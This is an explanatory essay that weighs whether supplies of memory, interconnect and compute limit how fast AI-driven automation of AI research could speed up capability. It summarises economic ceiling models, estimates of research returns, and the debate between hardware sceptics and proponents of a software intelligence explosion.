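# Do memory and interconnect supply limits bound how fast AI capability could explode?

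## How AI could speed up its own development, and what hardware it runs on

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. It is already partly under way. By mid-August 2026, coding agents (AI models that write and run software with little supervision) at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents worked fewer hours in total than the research staff. People there still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

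Some forecasters expect this process to speed AI progress up so much that systems would go from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it in a short time, which they call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that AI runs on processors, memory chips, cables and power plants, and that the factories that make this equipment take years to build. The question is whether the supply of hardware, especially memory and the links between chips, limits how fast AI capability could rise.

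Whether AI's acceleration takes months or years matters mainly for safety. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values, and many safety experts doubt that it would keep up if the rest of AI development accelerated rapidly (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, which is pursuing such systems, writes that it cannot assume alignment would keep up. If the pace depended on building chip factories, governments would have years of warning, because the construction is easy to see. But Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think that the first AI able to automate all of AI development could lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, on a fixed amount of computing power. They add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware or requiring safety tests above some threshold of computation.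 Software progress that fast would soon make those measures useless for judging what the leading developers could do.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

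*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) has since broken the argument into steps. The loop starts with a model that can do some of the research, such as proposing a change to the training method, writing the code and running the test. The changes that work raise algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less compute (processing capacity) to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, and capability rises with effective compute. The same chips can therefore train a better model, which does more research, and the loop repeats without anyone buying new hardware.

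There is also a slower, financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment, the developer spends that money on more chips, and the extra chips train even better models. A hardware shortage directly slows this loop. Its effect on the research loop is less obvious, and most of the disagreement is about that effect.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because progress could slow down even if machines did all the research. Ideas tend to get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven,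 so progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as hardware or human researchers. History gives some reason to doubt that this will happen, because steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. However, those industries' products could not do the research, whereas AI could help develop better AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

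AI may also speed up some parts of its development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would fall by only half, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with code that runs a finished model faster, and less with designing new model architectures.

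Research may also need some ingredient that clever AI models cannot replace, and the leading candidate is compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. One of their two statistical models implied that research labour can substitute for compute, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, implied that it cannot.

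### Three uses of compute

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into research runs that test ideas, including the smaller trial runs engineers use to prepare for that training run. Inference compute is used to run trained models. Most of it serves paying customers and the public, but AI agents that do research also use it, so a developer that wants more automated researchers needs more inference compute to run them.

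In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training run accounted for about 10% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Nearly all the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does, between jobs or while someone hunts for a bug.

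Inference also takes a large part of the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on compute for inference.

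A shortage of training compute would make the next model weaker than it could have been, a shortage of experimental compute would delay tests of good ideas, and a shortage of inference compute would leave fewer agents to come up with ideas. But developers can and do move much of their hardware from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was. The extreme case comes right after a training run ends. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware that trains a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies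 of it.

### Inside an AI server

The standard unit for counting AI hardware is the H100, a processor that Nvidia released in 2022. Analysts convert newer, faster chips into "H100-equivalents". A typical H100 server holds eight of the chips. Each chip can perform just under a thousand trillion calculations a second if the data arrives in time.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the processor with data. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, connected to it by thousands of very short wires. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from it. The processor's internal memory is far too small to hold a large model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they stay in HBM and the processor reads them as needed.

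Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Inside the eight-processor server, each H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. The network to other servers runs at roughly a tenth of that speed, which is one reason newer designs use the fast links to connect 72 processors across a whole rack. Power supply units convert the building's current to the low voltages that chips use. The server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and nearly all of it becomes heat that fans or liquid must remove.

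Training and answering load this equipment differently. In each training step, the servers run a large batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text and calculate a correction for every weight. Each weight read from memory is used on thousands of words in the batch, so the arithmetic usually takes up most of the time. Training also uses the links heavily, because thousands of processors work on different parts of the batch and have to combine their corrections before the next step can start. If the links are slow, all the processors sit idle. Memory has to hold the corrections and many intermediate results as well as the weights.

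When a model answers, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design it must read every weight from memory for each token. A model with 35 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. Reading all the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A processor serving a single conversation would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this waiting by serving many conversations at once, so that each reading of the weights is shared among them. But each conversation also needs space in HBM for a processed record of its text so far, which limits how many a processor can serve at once. For agents that work through long tasks, the amount and speed of the memory can matter more than the processor's rated speed. When a model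 is too large for one processor, the links between processors matter too, because the processors that share the model must exchange partial results for every token.

Low memory and interconnect bandwidth can keep a chip from reaching its peak rate of calculation. One example is the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to Denain and Wu, it matches the H100's peak rate but has lower memory and interconnect bandwidth. They therefore assumed that Chinese companies using it got only 15% to 35% of the peak rate during the main phase of training, which is lower than Epoch AI usually assumes.

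### Installed hardware and new hardware

A shortage of memory chips limits how much AI hardware manufacturers can add each year (the flow), but it doesn't reduce the hardware already working in data centres (the stock). Epoch AI puts the world's stock of AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, that hardware would go on training models and running agents until it wore out, which takes years.

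Still, when a stock of computing hardware grows this fast, most of it is new. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later (plausibly anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million), so nearly four fifths of the later total was added within that year. If OpenAI could add only as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, its capacity would grow by 78%, after more than quadrupling the year before. A supply limit that held annual additions constant would therefore slow growth a great deal without stopping it.

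A limit on the world's supply of new compute doesn't strictly limit any one developer's growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a company with enough money could keep growing for a while by outbidding others for existing compute. More efficient algorithms also increase what a developer can do with all its existing chips, as fast as engineers can implement them. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a developer's effective compute as much as doubling its number of chips.

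Economists call supply inelastic when it rises little in the short run, however much buyers offer. For example, when a city suddenly becomes popular, rents jump, but builders can finish only the homes they have already begun, and it takes years of high prices before there are many more. Until then, higher rents mostly affect who lives in the existing homes. AI hardware is similar because of how long each step takes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives typical delays of about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build a new factory. Estimating how inelastic the supply of memory and AI chips is requires production figures and information about what manufacturers have already begun to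 build.

People draw three different conclusions from these facts. The first is that hardware supply sets the pace, because even a vast number of AIs doing research would have to test their ideas on scarce compute. Researchers from leading AI companies expected this when interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The second is that better algorithms could drive a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson defend this possibility, which they call a software intelligence explosion. The third is that AI would also speed up hardware production, first by designing better chips and later through robots that build and run the factories.

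## The case that hardware sets the pace

The fullest argument for this position is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They accept that AI might automate AI research and that progress would then speed up for a while, but they don't think the speed-up could go far on a fixed stock of compute. They call an explosion driven by software alone "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one".

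### Research needs experiments

Researchers can seldom prove on paper that an idea for training models more efficiently will work. They usually find out by comparing a model trained with the change to one trained without it, which occupies processors for hours or weeks. A million automated researchers could write the code for a million such tests in an afternoon, but the tests would then have to wait for the same chips.

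Researchers could get more out of the same chips by choosing tests more carefully, stopping the hopeless ones early and trying ideas on smaller models first. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the sceptics' case before arguing against it. The sceptics he describes accept that such savings are possible, but reply that they run out while ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 tests a month. If one test in 20 turns up an improvement, the developer gets 50 improvements a month. Once the easy ideas have gone and only one test in 200 succeeds, the same chips yield five.

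The developers of the chess program Stockfish keep records of the tests they run on proposed changes, which give an idea of how the need for tests grows. From those records, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates returns to research of about 0.83. At that rate, the developers had to run about 2.3 times as many tests a day for each doubling of the program's efficiency to keep it improving steadily. The margin of error is wide enough that the true multiple could be below two. Chess programs also take far less compute to test than language models.

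For AI, the evidence is more circumstantial. Erdil and Barnett observe that, of the software fields they know of, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, extended the point in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a podcast interview he and Erdil did with Patel. Besiroglu said that traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, close to the rate at which hardware improved. AI software did the same until the deep learning era, then sped up just as developers began to use much more compute. New algorithms also tend to come from companies with many processors rather than from universities. Several major ones were ways of using hardware better, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which lets more processors work in parallel.

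Patel wasn't convinced that the parallel growth showed cause and effect, and pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that if research needs both good ideas and compute, a lack of either can hold a company back, so a badly run laboratory can lose despite having more chips. That reply addresses the OpenAI example but not the doubt about causation. Rich companies get both the best researchers and the most chips, so their record can't show which mattered more.

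Erdil and Barnett also argue from earlier automation. They wrote that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already taken over much of the work of research without dramatically speeding up science. This was a fair point in early 2025, but automation has since gone much further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

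### A formula with a ceiling

Davidson makes the objection more exact with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour by people or AIs. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the research depends on compute, and ρ reflects how easily labour can replace compute. K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1, and Y = 6 means progress six times as fast as now.

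Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The two parameters are related by ρ = (σ−1)/σ. If σ is 1, ρ is 0. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so adding more of one raises output less and less unless the other also increases.

If compute stays at K = 1 while the number of researchers grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero when ρ is negative. With ρ = −0.4, for example, a million times today's labour gives L^ρ of only 0.004. In the limit the labour term vanishes, leaving Y = α^(1/ρ), the highest speed that progress can reach on today's compute.

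Davidson sets α at 0.5. With ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would only double the pace of progress. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), a little under 6, and with ρ = −0.2 it is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), which has no ceiling. With α = 0.5, the pace grows as the square root of labour.

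The speeds below are multiples of today's pace, with compute fixed and α = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The four cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of 500 with a million times. Companies almost never multiply their researchers a thousandfold while leaving everything else alone, so we can learn little from ordinary experience about which case describes AI research. Besiroglu complained in the interview with Patel that the data rarely include the very lopsided expansions needed to measure the bottleneck.

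The ceiling also depends on α, and setting α to one half may favor the optimists. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, α is the share of research spending that goes to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two thirds. With that value, the ceiling drops from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

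### A number from manufacturing

When they wrote, Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing. They cite a 2014 version of work by Oberfield and Raval. The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector.

The inputs in that work are labour and capital, meaning workers and machinery. Factories in high-wage areas use more machinery per worker, and Oberfield and Raval used the size of that difference to estimate σ for a single plant at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. High wages might partly reflect the technology of the local factories, so they also used wage differences that came from other causes, such as a pleasant climate. They then allowed for competition between plants. When wages rise, factories that rely more on machines win customers from those that rely more on workers, so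 the sector as a whole shifts towards machinery by more than any one plant does. This movement of customers accounts for about a third of the total effect.

Epoch AI used 0.7, the top of the range. If α is one half, that makes ρ about −0.43 and the ceiling about 5. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives his figure of 6.) The bottom of the range, 0.5, gives a ceiling of 2. A sceptic could argue for a value below 0.5 on the grounds that one AI company is more like a single plant than a whole sector.

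Erdil and Barnett infer from the figure of 0.7 that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. This would limit the total improvement, whereas the ceiling limits only its speed. A developer that moved at five times today's speed indefinitely would pass a tenfold gain quite soon. Erdil and Barnett don't show their calculation, and Davidson wasn't sure how they reached their conclusion.

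Accounting for ideas getting harder to find gives a result close to Epoch AI's figure. Suppose each doubling of efficiency halves the pace of progress that a given amount of research can achieve. A developer whose research effort has reached its ceiling of five times today's level would be back at today's pace once efficiency had risen fivefold, and would keep slowing after that. If it takes two doublings to halve the pace, efficiency would rise 25-fold before progress slowed to today's pace. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on both σ and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

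Whitfill and Wu prove a more general version. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate θA^(φ−1)F^λ, where F is research effort, which comes from the same kind of production function. The constant θ sets the scale, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and φ reflects whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F can't rise above a certain level, however many AIs contribute. Growth can then keep accelerating only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

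The manufacturing figure deserves little weight. Oberfield and Raval list other economists' estimates of σ that run from 0.5 to 1.6, and above 1 there is no ceiling. They also show that σ moves closer to 1 if technology has time to adapt to new prices. Small errors in σ change the ceiling a lot. With α at one half, the ceiling is 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. Epoch AI itself calls the evidence low-quality and uses the comparison with other industries as a reason for caution. Davidson expects labour to replace compute more easily in AI research than in factories.

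One argument from Ho and Whitfill is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require σ to be below 1. It concerns the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. If the returns are above 1, the feedback loop accelerates. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. That is high enough for acceleration if automation multiplies all the inputs to research. But if it multiplies only the labour, and compute makes up two thirds of the input, the returns fall to a third of those estimates, or about 0.4 to 0.6, even in the Cobb-Douglas case. The loop then fades out without reaching a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill stress that the underlying data are poor and could bias the estimates in either direction.

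### From compute to factories

Nothing so far explains why a developer couldn't get more compute. If K can change, the ceiling becomes α^(1/ρ) × K, so the maximum pace of research is proportional to research compute. If a developer with practically unlimited AI labour took two years to double its research compute, its pace of research would also take two years to double.

If OpenAI moved all its inference compute to research, it would roughly double its research compute, K, but it could do this only once and would lose its customers. Outbidding rivals for chips doesn't increase the industry's total supply, which is limited to what manufacturers produce. K includes only working systems, so extra processors add nothing to it without high-bandwidth memory. The part in shortest supply therefore determines how fast research compute can grow.

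In Erdil and Barnett's account, any acceleration would therefore last only until somebody had to do the "physical work of obtaining more GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI processor). Their supply is inelastic because new factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues point out that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may also come to limit compute. Besiroglu told Patel that training compute could perhaps grow another 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

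A factor of a thousand is still large, and the sceptics don't expect AI to stall. They doubt that its progress could suddenly far outpace growth in hardware. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that compute will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030, though it lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. If research were limited by compute alone, more chips would keep offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, much as they seem to have done so far, and progress would stay rapid.

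Erdil and Barnett do eventually expect a great acceleration. They say AI could speed up chip production, but only after companies use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that supply that chain. By then, AI would have transformed a large part of the economy, and the public would have seen it happen.

### What the argument assumes

The fact that experiments use compute is not enough to establish the conclusion. The version with a ceiling also requires σ to be well below 1, because the ceiling rises as σ approaches 1, and a ceiling of 500 times today's pace would offer little reassurance. Evidence from AI companies doesn't settle whether σ is that low, since Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite answers. Ho and Whitfill's version doesn't require a ceiling, but it does require compute to make up a large share of research and the returns to research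 to be no higher than they estimate.

The hardware case also depends on useful experiments continuing to need a lot of compute. One of Davidson's main replies is that if better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Sceptics answer that the experiments worth running grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it does. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in huge models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones.

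Scale-dependent algorithms are methods whose benefit grows with training compute. If most progress comes from them, cleverer researchers can't get far without bigger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this argument suggestive but says the evidence for it is shaky.

Finally, the argument requires that ideas keep getting harder to find and that hardware production stay slow even with AI's help. Other industries provide long-running evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the claim about hardware production is a forecast about factories that don't yet exist.

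Sceptics of a software explosion are less certain than their critics sometimes suggest. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, calls his arguments against such an explosion "not very strong" and says that if they fail, an explosion is about as likely as not. He gave about a 10% chance that, during the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

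## The case that better software can outrun hardware

Eth and Davidson ask whether software would still improve faster and faster if nobody added any chips once AI could do all the work of AI research. They chose a deliberately unfavourable case. In reality companies would keep buying chips, which would make an acceleration even more likely. Eth and Davidson's answer depends mostly on one number, the return to research, or r.

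### The return to research

The return to research is the number of times software doubles each time the field's cumulative research effort doubles. Software means everything that goes into an AI system except hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that let a model act as an agent. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the AIs improve at research by an equivalent amount.

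More copies and better copies of an AI have different effects on the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. On that definition, gains in capability alone can't sustain the loop on fixed compute, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks. Efficiency gains can sustain it because they let those chips run more AI researchers.

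Let S be the level of software and R the cumulative research effort, both set to 1 on the day that AI takes over the research. Then:

S = R^r

R grows at a rate proportional to the number of AI researchers at work, and on a fixed stock of chips that number is proportional to S. The percentage growth rate of S is therefore proportional to S^(1−1/r). If r is 1, the exponent is zero and software improves at a constant percentage rate. Each improvement raises the growth rate if r is above 1 and lowers it if r is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's equation has the same threshold, with r equal to λ/(1−φ), as long as research effort rises in proportion to efficiency.

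To double S, the researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The table shows how many days each doubling takes if the first takes 30. Eth and Davidson also use a month for illustration. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025 and guess that automated researchers would cut this to a month or two.

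| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| 3rd | 42 | 30 | 24 |
| 4th | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| 5th | 60 | 30 | 19 |
| 10th | 143 | 30 | 11 |
| Total for ten doublings | 738 | 300 | 188 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better, which takes six months with r = 1.2 and two years with r = 0.8. The formula for r = 1.2 gives infinitely many doublings within about 275 days, so it must break down before then. The value of r matters less over the first few months. After four months, software would be 32 times better with r = 1.2 and about ten times better with r = 0.8. Even a loop that is slowing down could therefore be alarming for a while if the first doubling came quickly enough.

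Growth with r above 1 has happened before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the example of the human population. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because a larger population had more people inventing better ways to farm. They add that such acceleration always ends eventually, for instance when the process approaches a physical limit.

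### Estimates of r

Before AI automates anything, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The most relevant early estimate comes from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning, and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

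Besides the 0.8 for computer chess, its central estimates for other fields are 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates are less informative about language models, because the reinforcement learning figure measures how little data a system needs, not how little compute, and the other three kinds of program mostly don't use deep learning. Eth and Davidson also estimate r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4, but they advise readers to treat that figure with great caution.

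They then adjust for what the image data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning models or giving them tools, might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. Their best guess after these adjustments is 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because experimental compute was growing throughout the period and would stop growing in their scenario.

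That last cut, halving r, is a judgement. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the ceiling formula, it is right if compute makes up half of the input to research. If compute makes up two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the range becomes about 0.3 to 1.3, and progress slows down over most of that range.

Better data haven't resolved this. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that all include values above and below 1. Epoch AI points out that some earlier analyses assumed slower software progress than occurred, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. The same analyses also ignored scale-dependent algorithms, and accounting for those makes an explosion look less likely.

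The return to research must also fall eventually, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is close. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 30, whereas the largest training runs in early 2025 already used nearly 100 times as many. If a person can learn to do research with that much computation, training methods still have a lot of room to improve. The brain estimate is rough, but because training runs keep growing, it would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to overturn this conclusion.

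Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no human decision to slow down. They were reluctant to publish an estimate in case readers took it too seriously. Davidson and colleagues think r is around 1, possibly slightly higher, and give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own.

### Replies to the ceiling argument

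According to the ceiling argument, even unlimited labour could speed up research only five- or sixfold on today's chips. Davidson gives his reasons for doubting this argument in the same Forethought note that presents it.

Davidson first objects to extrapolating so far from the economic estimates. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. He calls this extrapolation "truly heroic", which is fair, since economists use the formula largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over anything like that range. But this objection only makes the sceptics' ceiling of five unreliable, and the true ceiling could as easily be lower as higher.

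The same estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of making them cleverer or faster at thinking, which is most of what people expect from better AI. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. With ρ = −0.4 and α at one half, the formula limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to 5.7 times, so if the researchers were assuming fixed compute, either their answer or the formula must be wrong.

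Eight guesses are weak evidence, and smarter researchers don't automatically raise the ceiling. Writing code faster only adds labour, but choosing better experiments lets a researcher learn more from each hour of computing, which works like extra compute and does raise the ceiling. The strength of Davidson's reply therefore depends on how much better superhuman AI would be at choosing experiments, and there is no data on that.

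Another reply is that labour and capital replace each other more easily over decades than over a year, and Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling, describes long-run economic growth fairly well. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that businesses at first have no good use for many new workers, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks rather than decades.

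The long-run pattern is real evidence, and Oberfield and Raval found something similar, but applying it to AI is speculative. The economy's stock of capital was also growing over those decades, so the record doesn't show what abundant labour can do with a fixed stock. Inventing a new way to do research may also take experiments. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AIs replace computer experiments by reasoning through the arithmetic of a neural network instead of running it. He rightly doesn't think this is practical, because the AIs would run on the same chips, and reasoning through each multiplication would use far more computing than running the network.

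His more fundamental reply is that better algorithms make experiments need less compute. If K in the formula stands for the number of experiments the chips can run, rather than the chips themselves, then better software raises both K and L. Doubling both doubles the pace of research, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling therefore keeps rising, and whether progress accelerates depends only on r. This would also answer Ho and Whitfill's objection, since software would multiply all the inputs to research, not only the labour.

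Davidson responds to sceptics who say that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not slow over that period.

This is his best reply because it rests on something that happened, but it doesn't settle the matter. Total experimental compute was growing three- to fourfold a year over the same period, so researchers could run more and more experiments at every smaller size. Nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when that growth stops.

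Davidson also thinks some of the proposed ceilings are too low. The economic estimates he has heard of imply a maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and doubts one below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as optimising every part of the system, running smaller experiments and stopping experiments early. He infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

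That inference rests mostly on intuition. It starts from a belief about how fast research could go and works backwards to the parameter that was supposed to determine that speed. It also depends on α. If compute makes up two thirds of research, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7.6, which Davidson's test would reject. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and thinks that position is worth exploring.

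His remaining reply is that the ceiling formula treats research like a chain that fails at its weakest link, whereas developers need only one route that works. Small experiments may predict the results of large ones well enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Or developers might get a long way by improving models after the main training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in a particular domain, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase.

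The logic is sound, since the sceptic has to show that compute blocks every route. But a software explosion would need at least one route to keep producing gains through many doublings, and a few impressive results don't show that any of them can. Some routes may also come to need much more compute. Eth and Davidson noticed in 2025 that fine-tuning was already taking longer and becoming more important.

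Davidson lists his reasons in roughly increasing order of importance, ending with the low ceilings and the single route that needs little compute. The evidence supports a different order. The point about extrapolation is enough to discredit Epoch AI's figure, and the point about experiments that need less compute comes closest to a positive case for a higher ceiling. Davidson's last two reasons depend much more on his sense of what very capable AIs could do.

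### When the bottleneck would come

Davidson thinks compute would probably become an obstacle, but only late. He considers the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 fairly unimportant while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much research labour as people do now, and very important once it supplies 100,000 times as much. This understates the importance of the choice at 1,000 times, where the formula gives a tenfold speed-up if ρ is −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up if ρ is 0. Still, even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic, and a bottleneck that arrived only after it would give society little protection.

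For his forecast, Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware. That 100,000-fold gain is nearly 17 doublings, which would take more than eight years at the six-month doubling time that he and Eth estimated for software efficiency. He gives such an explosion a 10% to 40% chance. His forecast differs less from Erdil's than their arguments do. The bottom of his range is close to the roughly 10% chance that Erdil gave to a somewhat milder speed-up within the following decade, and Davidson found it hard to tell whether he really disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion.

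### The time it takes to train a model

A developer with plenty of compute would still have to wait for each new model to train. If every improvement requires a new model, each round of improvement takes at least as long as training that model.

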